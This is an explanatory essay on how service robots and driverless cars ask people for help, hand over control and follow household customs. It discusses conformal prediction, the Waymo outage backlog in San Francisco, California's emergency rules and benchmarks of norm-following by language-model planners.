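A language model can be confident and wrong, so a robot that asks for help only when the model's confidence is low may not ask when it needs to. A confidence score of 0.8 doesn't mean that the answer is right 80 per cent of the time. In *Robots That Ask For Help*, Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023) dealt with this by checking the model's scores against situations where they already knew the right answer. Their method, KnowNo, uses conformal prediction, a statistical technique that turns unreliable scores into a set of options with a known chance of containing the right one.

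The language model receives the instruction and a written description of the scene, and proposes four next steps. The software adds a fifth option, "an option not listed here", and the model scores all five. Before the robot starts work, its designers run the same procedure on practice situations and mark the right option in each.

Suppose they have 99 practice situations and want the robot to be right at least 85 per cent of the time. They list the scores that the model gave to the right options, from highest to lowest, and take the 85th as the cutoff. (The general rule is to add 1 to the number of situations, multiply by 0.85 and round up.) Say the 85th score is 0.2. Then:

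prediction set = every option that scores at least 0.2

At the junction on the ward, the model might give the day room 0.55, the corridor 0.30 and the other three options a combined 0.15. Two options reach the cutoff, so the robot asks the nurse to choose. If the day room had scored 0.9, it would have been the only option to reach the cutoff, and the robot would have gone ahead without asking. Designers who wanted 95 per cent would use the 95th score as the cutoff, which is lower, so more options would reach it and the robot would ask more often.

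The guarantee follows from the ranking. If a new situation is the same kind as the practice ones, its right option is equally likely to fall anywhere in the list, so that option has at least an 85 per cent chance of reaching the cutoff and entering the set. If it is the only option in the set, the robot picks it. Otherwise, the person does.

Ren and colleagues tested this in an office kitchen, where they gave a wheeled robot with an arm instructions like "place the bowl in the microwave" when one of the two bowls was metal. With a target success rate of 85 per cent, the robot chose the right plan in 87 per cent of trials and asked for help in 67 per cent. A simpler rule, which added up the model's scores until they passed a fixed total, needed help in 81 per cent of trials to do as well. With no help, the robot chose the right plan in 62 per cent of trials.

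The robot completed only 76 per cent of the tasks, though, because the guarantee covers only the choice of plan, and the arm sometimes failed to carry out a correct one. The guarantee also doesn't limit how often the robot asks people for help. When Ren and colleagues swapped in GPT-3.5, a weaker model that tended to favour the options labelled D and E, KnowNo still met its target for planning but asked for help 86 per cent of the time.

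#### Where the guarantee weakens

The proof assumes that new situations come from the same mix as the practice ones. Suppose the hospital collected its 99 situations in an ordinary month when nobody on the ward died. On the afternoon of the death, the model gives the day room 0.95 and the robot drives in without asking. The cutoff was right for an ordinary month, but the proof doesn't guarantee that it will work after a death, because none of the practice situations included one.

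Adding a few bereavements to the practice set would help less than expected, because the 85 per cent is an average over all situations. If families use the day room in 1 per cent of cases, a robot can get all of those cases wrong and still be right 85 per cent of the time overall.

Ren and colleagues list other conditions. The written description must include everything that matters. If the camera software reports only "four people, seated", nothing in the description will raise the language model's measured uncertainty. The person must also answer correctly. KnowNo therefore works better when an order is ambiguous, with two plausible readings, than when something unforeseen leaves the robot with a single, wrong reading.

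### Getting help and carrying on afterwards

Some problems appear only when the robot tries something and fails. A robot that drops a bottle on the floor may keep looking for it on the table until somebody intervenes. *On-Demand Human Assistance for Task Continuation under Physical Action Failures* (Hasegawa, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a system built to handle such failures, using two robots that collect rubbish. One picks things up with an arm, and the other carries them away in a box.

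OpenAI's o3 language model chooses one action at a time from five: go somewhere, detect an object, pick it up, put it down, or ask for help. After each of the first four, the software checks whether the action worked. For a grasp, it checks that the arm can reach the position, then uses a camera image to check whether the gripper is holding anything. If the action failed, the model can try again or write a request to an operator, such as "The target object could not be found, so please grasp it instead". Planning then pauses while the operator, wearing a headset, steers the arm remotely.

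When the operator has finished, they type what they did, such as picking up the towel and putting it on the other robot. The model uses this report to plan its next step. Without it, the model might send the arm to look for a towel that is already in the box. The medicine robot needs a similar message if a nurse takes a drug from its drawer while it is stuck, or it will deliver an empty drawer.

Twelve people tried the system in a mock home with six pieces of rubbish and a 25-minute limit. Three pieces were easy to collect, such as a snack cup, and three were hard, such as crumpled paper that the camera software often missed.

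| Who did the work | Easy pieces collected | Hard pieces collected | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person steering both robots throughout | 1.2 | 1.5 | 2.7 |
| The robots, with help on request | 1.0 | 0.7 | 1.6 |
| The robots alone | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Help on request was clearly better than no help. The difference between help on request and full steering was not statistically significant, but with twelve people that is weak evidence that the two are equally good, and the difference on the hard pieces was large. Everyone also did the conditions in the same order, beginning with full steering, so they had practiced with the controls for close to an hour before they first answered a request. The score of zero is partly due to o3, a model from April 2025, and to software that let the robots repeat a failed action until time ran out.

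The helpers caused some of the trouble. Some typed instructions that the robot couldn't act on when they needed to take the controls. Others made the robots collide while putting something in the box. Questionnaires showed no clear difference in workload between steering throughout and helping on request, although some participants said that helping was less tiring. The experiment also doesn't separate the value of the typed report from that of the physical help, because no group had only one of them.

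Hasegawa and colleagues did not examine in detail what happens when the software's own check is wrong. If the software wrongly detects a bottle in the gripper from the camera image, the robot does not request help, so somebody has to notice the error and step in.

### Whether anyone will step in unasked

Designers often count on a person to step in. The probability that someone will intervene when the robot has not asked for help is called the override propensity, and it may be low for a nurse with six patients to look after. Banik and Hovakimyan (2026), in *Principled Authority Switching for Shared Autonomy in Human-Robot Teams*, include this probability in a model called Flip-Team. Only the person or the robot steers at any one time, so their control is not blended. They share the aim of keeping the total cost down.

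While the robot is in control, there are three possibilities. The robot can carry on. The person can override it without being asked, which happens with probability p. Or the two can agree on a handover, which is certain to happen. Write D for the cost advantage of the person, meaning how much lower the future cost would be with her in control. Switching costs the person h, for the effort of breaking off and getting her bearings, and costs the robot a, which has nothing to do with the arbitration weight α. Compared with letting the robot carry on, the extra costs are:

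override = h − p × D

handover = h + a − D

An override is better than carrying on if D is at least h ÷ p. It is better than a handover if D is at most a ÷ (1 − p). Both can be true only if the propensity is high enough:

p ≥ h ÷ (h + a)

Banik and Hovakimyan use h = 0.3 and a = 0.2, which gives a threshold of 0.6. The penalty in their model grows with the square of the system's distance from its target, so the following figures assume a distance of 1. A person with a propensity of 0.7 should override when her advantage lies between 0.3 ÷ 0.7 = 0.43 and 0.2 ÷ 0.3 = 0.67. Below that range, the robot may as well carry on. Above it, the robot should hand over, because too much is at stake to leave to a 70 per cent chance.

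With a propensity of 0.3, an override would need an advantage of at least 1 and at most 0.29, which is impossible. The robot should therefore never count on being overridden, and should ask for a handover once the advantage exceeds h + a, or 0.5. Banik and Hovakimyan's stated rule would trigger the handover earlier, at 0.29. That looks like a mistake, because under their own cost terms a handover at an advantage of 0.4 is 0.1 worse than carrying on.

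The threshold is also higher for an operator who is out of practice at taking over. If the penalty for getting her bearings is 0.8 instead of 0.3, the threshold rises from 0.6 to 0.8. She would then have to be more ready to step in, even though the lack of practice has probably made her less ready.

#### The simulated test

Banik and Hovakimyan tried the model on a simulated drone descending to a set height, and averaged the results over 1,000 runs.

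| Who controls the drone | Total cost | Average number of switches | Time under human control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flip-Team decides | 40.5 | 1.8 | 56% |
| Always the human | 43.2 | 0 | 100% |
| Always the robot | 45.6 | 0 | 0% |
| The human whenever the error is large | 55.3 | 0.9 | 41% |

In the last row, switching to a person whenever performance dropped did worse than never switching, even though many designers would try it first. Banik and Hovakimyan attribute this to switching without considering its drawbacks or the chance that the person would respond.

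In the conclusion of their paper, Flip-Team's cost is 35 per cent lower than the human's and 47 per cent lower than the robot's, but the figures in the paper's table work out to 6 and 11 per cent.

The "human" was a second automatic controller rather than a person. It corrected errors quickly at a high cost, and its propensity was preset to 0.3 at the start, 0.7 during the middle of the descent and 0.4 near the end. Each descent lasted three seconds. A real person could hardly take control and give it back in that time, so the costs are weak evidence of how the method would work with one.

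The formulas also leave the meaning of p somewhat unclear. The model counts h against the person even when she doesn't step in, which is odd if p is the chance that she will. It makes more sense if p is the chance that an attempted override works, and *Flip-Team* (2026), a companion paper by the same two researchers, defines it that way. The difference matters on a ward because the robot needs to alert a nurse who hasn't noticed it, whereas an override button that fails when she presses it needs repair.

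Banik and Hovakimyan suggest estimating a real operator's propensity by dividing the number of times she overrides the robot by the number of chances she had to do so. If the result falls below the threshold, the system should alert her or make it easier to take over. However, those chances include all the times when the robot was doing well. An attentive nurse supervising a good robot would almost never override it, so she would score near zero and get repeated, needless alerts. A fairer estimate would count only the occasions when an override was needed, though someone would have to review the recordings to identify them.

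### When a whole fleet asks at once

Driverless taxis are a large-scale example of robots asking people for help. Waymo, the largest operator in the United States, has staff who answer specific questions from its cars, and the car's software may use or reject their advice. The staff don't drive the cars or watch them continuously. According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 of them were on duty at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 cars.

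This arrangement avoids most of the difficulty of a handover, since nobody has to start steering a moving car without warning. It may also leave a helper unable to move a car that won't go. However, Interaksyon's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* reports that some staff in the United States can prompt a stopped car to creep out of a traffic lane at 2 miles per hour. Waymo told a senator that those staff had never done this outside training.

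On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses in San Francisco (Fortune, 2025), and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo's cars were designed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where drivers take turns, but Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that a car would sometimes ask a person to confirm its choice first. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, and the requests came in so fast that a backlog built up. Cars waited in the road for answers, some in the middle of intersections.

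According to SFCTA, San Francisco's county transportation authority, city figures presented at a hearing in March 2026 show that the waiting cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters going to two fires, one of them the substation fire. People had to retrieve at least 63 cars by hand. SFCTA says more than 1,500 cars stalled, but Wang (2026), in *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*, describes the underlying figure as nearly 1,600 stoppages of two minutes or more, and one car may have stopped several times.

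#### Why the helpers ran out

A little arithmetic shows how quickly this can happen. The numbers here are illustrative and not Waymo's. Suppose a city has 800 cars, each of which asks for help once every two hours, and each answer takes a minute:

helpers busy on average = 800 × 0.5 requests an hour × 1 minute ÷ 60 = 6.7, or about 7

Now the lights go out, and each car asks 20 times an hour:

helpers busy on average = 800 × 20 requests an hour × 1 minute ÷ 60 = 267

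A cautious company might keep 20 helpers on duty, three times what it normally needs. Together they can answer 1,200 requests an hour, so each of the 800 cars gets one answer every 40 minutes. In that time, a car spends about two minutes driving, one being helped and 37 standing still.

Staffing for an average day works when the cars need help at different times. In a power cut they all meet the same problem at once, and because they run the same software, they all request help. A company could keep a few hundred people on standby, but reducing the number of requests is cheaper. Waymo mainly responded by sending its cars information about power cuts so that they would cross dark junctions "more decisively". It had introduced the confirmation checks as a precaution when its fleet was smaller. It is hard to judge whether dropping some of them makes the cars less safe, because Waymo's account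 doesn't include how often a helper's answer changed what a car did.

Once a helper has confirmed that the lights are out across a district, that answer could also cover the next hundred cars, and nobody should need to confirm it again for each one. Helping cars one at a time may not clear the road. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society pointed out that some of the stranded taxis were blocking others, and somebody had to work out which to free first.

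Where a robot waits matters most when the wait is long. A car that stops at a junction is a minor nuisance if somebody answers within five seconds, but it blocks traffic if the answer takes half an hour. A car that has waited more than a minute or so should therefore pull over as best it can.

At the hearing, Waymo said the surge of requests had also slowed its answers on its phone line for emergency services. The Voice of San Francisco reports that the city's emergency dispatchers called the line 31 times and that one of them spent 53 minutes on hold. An emergency line needs its own staff because firefighters are most likely to call when other staff are busy handling requests from the cars.

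### How police and firefighters can direct or move a driverless car

California had already passed a law, AB 1777, in 2024 that gave the emergency services several ways to deal with driverless cars. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles adopted detailed rules in April 2026 and summarises them in *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The emergency provisions came into force on 1 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) sets out what the act requires of companies.

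| Tool | What it allows | Where it may fall short |
|---|---|---|
| A dedicated telephone line, with a response within 30 seconds | An officer can ask the company to move a car or immobilise it | The person who answers may be unable to move the car |
| A two-way voice link in the car | An officer at the roadside can talk to the company's staff | It relies on the company having staff free |
| An electronic boundary around an emergency | Officials can order a company's cars out of an area and keep others from entering. The company must direct them to leave within two minutes | A car that has stalled can't drive out |
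| Manual control | An officer can move the car, or have it moved | It takes an officer away from the emergency |

The boundary is the only one of these tools that deals with many cars at once, and it doesn't depend on any car recognising that something is wrong. San Francisco's fire and emergency departments had asked Waymo to connect its software to their "avoid the area" notices. At the hearing in March, Waymo's representative would not commit to this, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026).

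The telephone line may not solve the problem even if someone answers at once. San Francisco's deputy fire chief told the hearing that remote staff sometimes can't move a stalled car, so firefighters have to do it. DeLatte (2026), in *Waymo blocks Dallas road as first responders rush to explosion*, reports that a deputy constable in Texas got into an empty Waymo and drove it out of the way of crews heading to a fatal gas explosion.

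Manual control is the last resort, and it works when other methods have failed. San Francisco's emergency director objected that it turns police and firefighters into "default roadside assistance". In Futurism's *Emergency Responders Say They're Now Unpaid "Roadside Assistance" for Confused Waymos*, Waymo replies that emergency workers had asked for the ability to move its cars and that it does not want them to use it routinely. Both positions are reasonable. A firefighter facing a blocked street needs to be able to move the car in seconds, but the company should bear the cost if this happens often. California's new rules help a little by requiring companies to report each time a car stops in a traffic lane and somebody has to drive or retrieve it, including how long it stood there and whether it blocked an emergency vehicle.

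Other authorities are taking similar steps. Texas now requires operators to have a licence and an emergency response plan, according to EMS1's *Texas tightens robotaxi rules after emergency response incidents* (2026). In July 2026 the head of NHTSA, the federal road safety regulator, wrote to the industry about cars that drove into emergency scenes or failed to respond to flares, smoke and flashing lights. The letter called this a "functional insufficiency", a term that treats the problem as a defect in the car, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). More helpers would not solve this problem, because a car that doesn't recognise a fire won't request help with it.

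It is too early to tell how well the Californian rules work. On the Fourth of July, three days after the rules came into force, driverless cars contributed to gridlock in San Francisco, according to CBS News' *Sacramento Waymo rollout expected next month as city prepares for driverless vehicles*. The same report mentions a proposed federal law that would require electronic boundaries nationwide, and quotes Waymo in favour of common minimum guidelines.

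### Help from whoever is nearby

The person nearest the robot is often a bystander. In *Expect the Unexpected* (2021), Honig and Oron-Gilad ask what would happen to Maggie, an imaginary 85-year-old whose robot assistant breaks down in a shopping centre. The robot is carrying her bags and can no longer detect obstacles. She can't carry it home, and she can't reasonably leave it there.

If Maggie can reach only the manufacturer, she has to hope an engineer can repair the robot remotely. Honig and Oron-Gilad would give her more people to turn to. She could lead the robot by the hand while it displays a warning to others. A security guard could put her shopping in a trolley and lock the robot away until a technician comes, or her daughter could collect them both. Each option depends on the designers' earlier decisions. The guard can move the robot only if its wheels turn freely, her daughter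 must be able to lift it into a car, and a stranger needs instructions simple enough to follow on the spot.

*Expect the Unexpected* then supposes that the robot starts a fire. The shoppers who would have helped with a faulty sensor are leaving the building, and worried owners of the same model are jamming the manufacturer's telephone line. Firefighters arrive who would not otherwise have been there. A plan that relies on the public may therefore fail in a crisis, when it is most needed, much as Waymo's telephone line did. The paper presents an argument rather than an experiment, but what happened in San Francisco supports it fairly well.

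Honig and Oron-Gilad advise companies to work out in advance how much each group of helpers can take on, to identify staff they can pull from other jobs, and to track how long problems take to solve, since rising times are an early sign of overload. They acknowledge that spare staff cost money on ordinary days, and that a robot that calls a guard or a relative has to share information about its owner, who may not want that.

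Bystanders can also make things worse. In 2023, activists in California stopped driverless cars by placing traffic cones on their bonnets, according to the State Assembly's overview. A robot that follows any stranger's advice gives such people another way to interfere, so it should ask bystanders only for help that is harmless if they get it wrong.

The medicine robot at the locked fire door could ask a passing visitor to push it closer to the wall, but not to open its drawer or confirm a new route. It would still page the nurse, because the visitor may walk on without helping. It shouldn't ask a relative coming out of the day room for anything, though its software may be unable to tell her from other visitors.

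## Letting people set local customs and make exceptions to them

People differ about how close a robot should stand when it speaks to them. *A framework for Culture-aware Robots based on Fuzzy Logic* (Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues, 2017) describes a 2013 experiment in which Arab and German participants placed a small humanoid robot at a comfortable distance for a conversation. None of them dealt with robots every day, so they relied on their habits with people. The Germans put the robot about 85 centimetres away and the Arabs about 65.

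Customs also affect how well people work with a robot. *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots* (Bruno, Chong and colleagues, 2017) summarises experiments in which American and Chinese participants solved a task with optional advice from a robot assistant. Participants trusted the robot more and worked with it more effectively when it followed their own culture's norms.

Robots in homes and hospitals run into many other customs. Some people expect a bow and others a wave, and families differ on whether to serve the eldest or the children first. In some households a robot may enter a bedroom after knocking, while in others it must wait for an answer. People's expectations also depend on the robot's job. Francis, Pérez-D'Arpino and colleagues (2023) suggest in *Principles and Guidelines for Evaluating Social Robot Navigation Algorithms* that a delivery robot should keep further from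 people than a robot guide.

Designers can preset a robot's behaviour for each culture, have it infer customs from what it sees, or let people tell it the rule.

### Starting from a cultural profile

CARESSES, a joint European and Japanese project that began in 2017, took the first approach. It aimed to build a care robot for older people that would start from general knowledge about a person's culture and then adjust to the individual.

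Research on customs tends to offer loose statements, such as that people in individualistic countries stand further apart, but a robot needs a distance in centimetres. Bruno, Mastrogiovanni and colleagues got from one to the other with fuzzy logic, which allows a value to belong partly to one category and partly to another. Their method has four steps:

1. Look up the country's individualism score, from 0 to 100, on a scale devised by the social psychologist Geert Hofstede. A high score means that people in that society mainly look after themselves and their immediate families.
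2. Work out how far the score belongs to a low group and how far to a high group. The researchers used clustering software to find these two groups in the scores of 110 countries.
3. Apply two rules: if the score is low, stand close, and if it is high, stand far away.
4. Weight each rule by how well it fits, and take the balance point of the result as the distance.

The average score for Arab countries, 38, gives a distance of 69.9 centimetres, and Germany's score of 67 gives 100.7. Bruno and colleagues say this agrees with the 2013 experiment. The two distances are in the right order, but the German one is almost 16 centimetres greater than the German participants wanted the robot to keep.

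They then added gender, on the basis of research showing that men tend to keep larger distances than women.

| | Woman | Man |
|---|---|---|
| Arab | 63.6 cm | 87.5 cm |
| German | 84.7 cm | 109.3 cm |

In the model, gender changes the robot's distance from a person by about 24 centimetres and nationality by about 21, so the robot stands further from an Arab man than from a German woman. Even within the model, then, nationality is a weak guide to where a particular person wants the robot. Age, deafness or a recent bereavement might well matter more, and the model includes none of them.

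#### The charge of stereotyping

*Towards socially-competent and culturally-adaptive artificial agents* (Bassetti, Blanzieri and colleagues, 2023) argues against treating culture as a fixed trait of an individual. Everybody belongs to several groups at once, such as a nation, a religion and a profession. These combine differently in different situations, and which of them matters can change within a single conversation. The paper adds that research treating culture as a stable trait has produced contradictory results. It favors having a robot adapt to the occasion instead. For example, guests at a friend's party in a Western country don't discuss their salaries, whatever their backgrounds.

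In *Paving the Way for Culturally Competent Robots*, Bruno and colleagues from CARESSES respond to the charge of stereotyping by requiring the robot to treat a cultural profile as a first guess and check it with the person. In their invented example, Mrs Christou is a 75-year-old who moved from Cyprus to Britain at 20. The robot guesses that she might like a respectful Greek form of address and asks whether she would prefer "Kyria Maria", and she says yes.

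That is a reasonable way to use a stereotype, because if the robot guesses wrong about her name, she can easily correct it. But in the same scenario the robot hugs her before asking her anything. She might no longer like hugs after 55 years in Britain, or might never have liked them, and an apology would not undo the hug. The robot can use a profile to decide what to ask, but it should get an answer before it touches anyone.

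#### The care-home trial

*The CARESSES Randomised Controlled Trial* (Papadopoulos, Castro and colleagues, 2021) tested the finished system in eight care homes in England and one in Japan. Of the 33 residents who completed the trial, 15 identified as English, 15 as Indian and 3 as Japanese. The researchers randomly assigned them to a Pepper humanoid robot with the full cultural system, a Pepper with a limited version, or their usual care with no robot. Residents with a robot had six sessions of up to three hours over two weeks, when they could talk to it, play games, listen to music or call their families.

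The full version began with a profile, so it might wave to an English resident and bring up football or the Second World War. The limited version had no profile, so it might bow to the same resident and ask about sumo wrestling. Both learned from the answers, but only the full version generalised from them. If a resident said he liked sumo, it guessed that he might also enjoy other parts of Japanese culture.

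Emotional wellbeing improved significantly more among residents with the full version than among those with usual care. The same was true when the researchers pooled both robot groups. Loneliness fell slightly in the robot groups, but not significantly.

These results provide little evidence about the value of cultural knowledge, because both significant comparisons are with people who had no robot. The residents may simply have enjoyed the company or the music. The groups also had only about eleven people each. The health survey has eight scales and the team compared the groups in four ways, so one or two significant results could have arisen by chance.

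For conversational distance, the robot in the trial started within three feet of the resident, who could then say how close it should be. This method was much simpler than fuzzy logic.

### Inferring customs from what people do

People would not have to explain their customs to a robot that learned them by watching. The robot would need to notice when a custom applied, know what the custom required and change its plan to fit.

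*NormAct* (Zhao, Song and colleagues, 2026) tested this in 550 simulated scenes where a robot could complete the same errand politely or rudely. For instance, it could cross a road at the crossing or walk through the traffic. Other scenes involved queues, private rooms, borrowed objects and running taps. The instruction mentioned only the errand, but the robot's view included everything it needed to work out the norm.

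The models GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3 Pro planned the robot's actions. On average they completed the errand 67.4 per cent of the time but followed the unstated norm only 24.7 per cent of the time. They did better when the instruction included a broad hint, such as a mention of traffic rules, and better still when it stated the exact rule.

Zhao and colleagues also found that giving Gemini 3 Pro a plain description of the relevant objects and people improved its behaviour more than giving it five general norms retrieved from a collection of 150,000. This suggests that the model had mostly learned the norms but failed to recognise when one applied.

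Models may lack knowledge of less familiar customs. *NormViz* (2026) tests them on 3,272 pairs of pictures from 16 countries. The pictures in each pair differ only in one behaviour, and a model has to judge whether the behaviour in each picture follows a local norm, breaks one or is unrelated to any. Across 21 models, performance was worst on countries of the Global South, including India, Indonesia and Kenya. *NormViz* attributes this mainly to weak reasoning about norms, since the models could generally see what was in the pictures. Training data covers queues and zebra crossings, but probably has far less about who eats first in a Kenyan home. A robot is therefore likely to infer customs least reliably in the places its designers know least about, and people there most need a way to correct it.

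A robot could fill some of these gaps by watching one household for months, but it would see only what people do, not why. Suppose every member of a family takes off their shoes at the door. More watching won't settle whether the robot's wheels count as shoes. *A/IS culture and context*, a page of extracts from the engineering association IEEE's guidelines on ethical design, points out that people don't hold robots and each other to identical norms. They may expect a robot, but not a human colleague, to work without breaks.

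Customs can also change faster than a robot learns them. When Europeans stopped shaking hands within a few weeks in 2020, a robot that learned by watching would at first have classed people who didn't shake hands as rude. If it updated too quickly, it would make the opposite mistake and drop a custom because one visitor ignored it.

A robot can still use inference to decide when to ask. If it sees a row of shoes by the door, it could stop on the mat and ask whether to come in. The IEEE guidelines recommend that a robot ask when its uncertainty passes a threshold, and that it also watch for trends, accept instruction and respond to complaints.

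### Telling the robot the rule

The most direct approach is for the people who live or work with the robot to tell it their customs. *LUDIUS* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, November 2026) tested how well current models follow customs given to them in writing. Each model controlled a simulated household robot that could search rooms, carry things, hand them over, knock on doors and speak. Another language model played the residents, mostly by choosing from reactions prepared in advance.

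The test has 750 scored episodes in six sets, each covering a simulated week. Three sets of 150 follow an older married couple, an engaged couple and two roommates. The other three have 100 episodes each and deal with safety, situations involving several people, and customs particular to one household. In the last set, a family is celebrating Seollal, the Korean Lunar New Year. The robot receives the family's rules beforehand, such as serving elders before children, along with a record of what people have said during the week.

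A robot passes an episode on household rules only if it follows the rule and still does what the person asked. In one of Kim and colleagues' examples, the household allows no speakers after ten at night, and at ten past eleven somebody wants to see the weather forecast. The robot should turn on the television with captions and no sound. It fails if it turns on the sound or refuses the request.

The table compares the Seollal episodes with those involving several people.

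| Model | Stated customs | Several people |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 87% | 71% |
| Grok 4.7 | 87% | 63% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 85% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 82% | 71% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 78% | 62% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 77% | 65% |

GPT-4o, a model from 2024, scored 37 and 13 per cent, so progress has been fast. But a robot that fails on one custom in seven would still irritate most families within a day.

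#### The reversal test

To test whether models did well on these episodes because they already knew about Korean New Year, Kim and colleagues reversed the rules in 11 of them. In one, the robot had to serve children before elders. Seven models ran each episode, for a total of 77 pairs of a model and an episode. In 57 pairs the model had passed under the original rule, and in 56 of those it also passed under the reversed one. GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, used both hands to give an elder something when the family's rule required it, and only one when the rule was reversed. The single failure doesn't show a preference for the traditional order, because Gemini 4 Argon used up its allowance of calls by repeatedly searching its memory.

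This is good evidence that people can override what a model has learned about a culture by telling it what their own household does. That matters to families whose customs differ from what is usual in their country, such as a Korean family that serves the children first. But the test left out the pairs in which the model had failed initially, so the result doesn't mean that models follow 98 per cent of stated rules.

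#### Rules that have ended

A robot can also go wrong when a rule stops applying. In another episode, Emma has an exam in the afternoon and asks for something filling. The family has a rule against eating seaweed soup before an exam. It had also set aside rice cakes and other food for a ceremony honouring its ancestors, but Grandma has since said that everyone may share that food, so the robot should bring Emma the rice cakes.

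Four of the eight robots that Kim and colleagues describe did so. All eight remembered to avoid the soup. But Kimi K3 told Emma that the ceremony food was off limits, and a smaller model that the researchers had trained told her to wait until a grandparent declared the ceremony over. Both missed that Grandma had already ended the restriction by releasing the food. GPT-6 Astra agreed to the rice cakes and wished Emma luck, but never fetched them.

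A designer can make the first kind of failure less likely by storing each rule with the condition that ends it. When Grandma releases the food, the software should mark the rule as finished. Otherwise the model has to find her remark among a week of conversations and infer that it cancels the rule.

#### What the scores leave out

Kim and colleagues acknowledge that real people may react differently from simulated residents, and that one family's customs can't represent every household's. The simulator also identifies each speaker for the robot, which a robot in a noisy kitchen would have to do itself. Somebody had already put the customs into words, too. Families rarely do this, because people tend to notice their own customs only when a guest breaks one. A real household would probably state its rules one at a time, often with annoyance, just after the robot made a mistake.

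That makes it important for robots to take correction well, and models are fairly good at it. In the household episodes, six leading models averaged about 88 per cent at changing course when somebody corrected them partway through an action. They averaged only 63 to 68 per cent at negotiating between people, keeping track of what each person knew, and judging what to tell whom. They are better at following one person's rule than at dealing with two people who want different things.

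### What to store with a rule

*Feats without Heroes (2016)*, a paper on ethical action by robots, offers a compact way to write a rule:

context → (not) obligatory or permitted → action or state

The context specifies when the rule applies. The last part can be an action, such as serving the eldest person first, or a state of affairs, such as nobody at the table going hungry. The difference matters for exceptions. If one way of bringing about a state would break another rule, the robot can look for a different way, which it can't do when the rule requires a particular action.

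This format doesn't include who made the rule or when it ends, and people need both in order to change it. Suppose a host has told the household robot to serve the eldest person first. At dinner, a guest with diabetes quietly asks it to bring her food straight away, because she has taken her insulin and the meal is running late. The robot could store the rule and the exception like this:

| | The host's rule | The guest's exception |
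|---|---|---|
| Who set it | The host | The guest |
| Where and when it holds | Meals in the dining room | This meal only |
| For whom | Everyone at the table | The guest |
| What the robot must do | Serve the eldest person first | See that she gets something to eat now |
| When it ends | When the host cancels it, with a check after six months | When she has eaten |
| What it cannot change | Speed near people, care with hot dishes, allergy warnings | The same |
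| If somebody objects | The host decides | She eats first, and they discuss it afterwards |

The robot should first check whether it can satisfy both people. Her exception describes a state, so a glass of juice from the kitchen may be enough. The robot can bring the juice right away and then serve the soup in the host's order, starting with the grandfather.

If soup is the only thing available, the robot should serve her first. Suppose serving out of order does 1 unit of harm, because it mildly offends the grandfather, and leaving her without food when she needs it does 100. The robot should then do what she asks whenever the chance that she needs the food exceeds 1 in 100, so it doesn't have to see her insulin pen first.

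The robot also has to be discreet, because announcing to the table that the guest has diabetes would create a social problem. It can tell the host that one guest needs to eat early without giving the reason. Bassetti and colleagues make a related point about an imaginary robot bartender. When a customer drops the sugar and apologises, the bartender should deal with the embarrassment as well as the order, for instance by saying that everybody has days like that. At dinner, briefly telling the grandfather that his soup is on its way would serve the same purpose.

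The exception expires when the meal is over, and the eldest person comes first again at breakfast. An exception with no end could become a standing habit, as a single push can when a robot generalises from it.

If the guest had asked to eat first because she found the custom silly, the robot should keep to the host's rule, though it could offer to ask the host. The host decides how the robot behaves in the shared parts of the home, and the guest would lose only a few minutes. But each guest decides what the robot does to them, so if the host had told it to greet every visitor with a hug, any visitor should be able to refuse without anyone's permission.

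### When people disagree about a custom

The hospital ward's ranking of who may give the robot which orders doesn't help when two people of equal standing disagree. Suppose a daughter wants the robot to bring the family tea in the day room, but her brother feels a machine has no place among mourners.

Obeying whoever spoke last would be one of the worst ways for the robot to handle this disagreement. It would set off with the tea, turn back when the brother objected, and set off again when his sister insisted.

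Kim and colleagues' scoring rules describe a better approach. In one episode, Margaret asks the robot to leave an open notebook where it is because she is still using it. Arthur then asks the robot to bring it to him so he can check a departure time. To pass, the robot must leave the notebook in place, explain the conflict and suggest an alternative, such as Arthur coming over to read it. In another example, one housemate wants the air conditioning on in the living room, but another housemate with a cold is sitting there, so the robot offers to cool the first housemate's bedroom.

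In the day room, the robot could offer to leave the tea outside the door, so that the daughter gets her tea and no machine comes in. If the brother and sister can't agree even on that, the robot should choose whichever option is easier to undo. Here that means staying out, because it can still come in a minute later but can't take back an interruption to a prayer. It should then tell a nurse that the family disagrees, because a person is much better able to talk to them.

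In larger groups, a vote can leave some people permanently on the losing side, even though it looks fair. Under the IEEE guidelines, designers should make sure that a robot's norms represent vulnerable and underrepresented members of a community as well as the dominant group. Often nobody needs to vote. If eight residents of a care home like the robot to pat their hands and four don't, it can pat only the hands of the eight who like it. A single rule is necessary only for things that people share, such as the music the robot plays at dinner. Even then, the home can alternate between evenings with music and evenings without it.

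The guidelines also recommend that robots document how they resolve such conflicts and make the record available. A household could show its rules on the robot's screen, as the ward can when the day room is closed, but the screen shouldn't show private reasons like the guest's.

### When the custom is wrong

Philosophers argue that a robot's conduct isn't good just because it follows local customs. People keep up a custom largely because others expect it of them, which explains why breaking it causes offence, but the custom may still be unjust. For much of American history, most white people supported norms of racial segregation, and a robot that learned local customs perfectly would have helped enforce segregation.

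A custom may have less support than it seems to. Psychologists found that many students on American campuses took part in heavy drinking they privately disliked, because each assumed the others approved. This is called pluralistic ignorance. A robot that learned from their behaviour would conclude that they liked heavy drinking, and if it then served drinks, it would make the custom look even more popular. A survey might not help, because people may give the answer they think everyone else would give.

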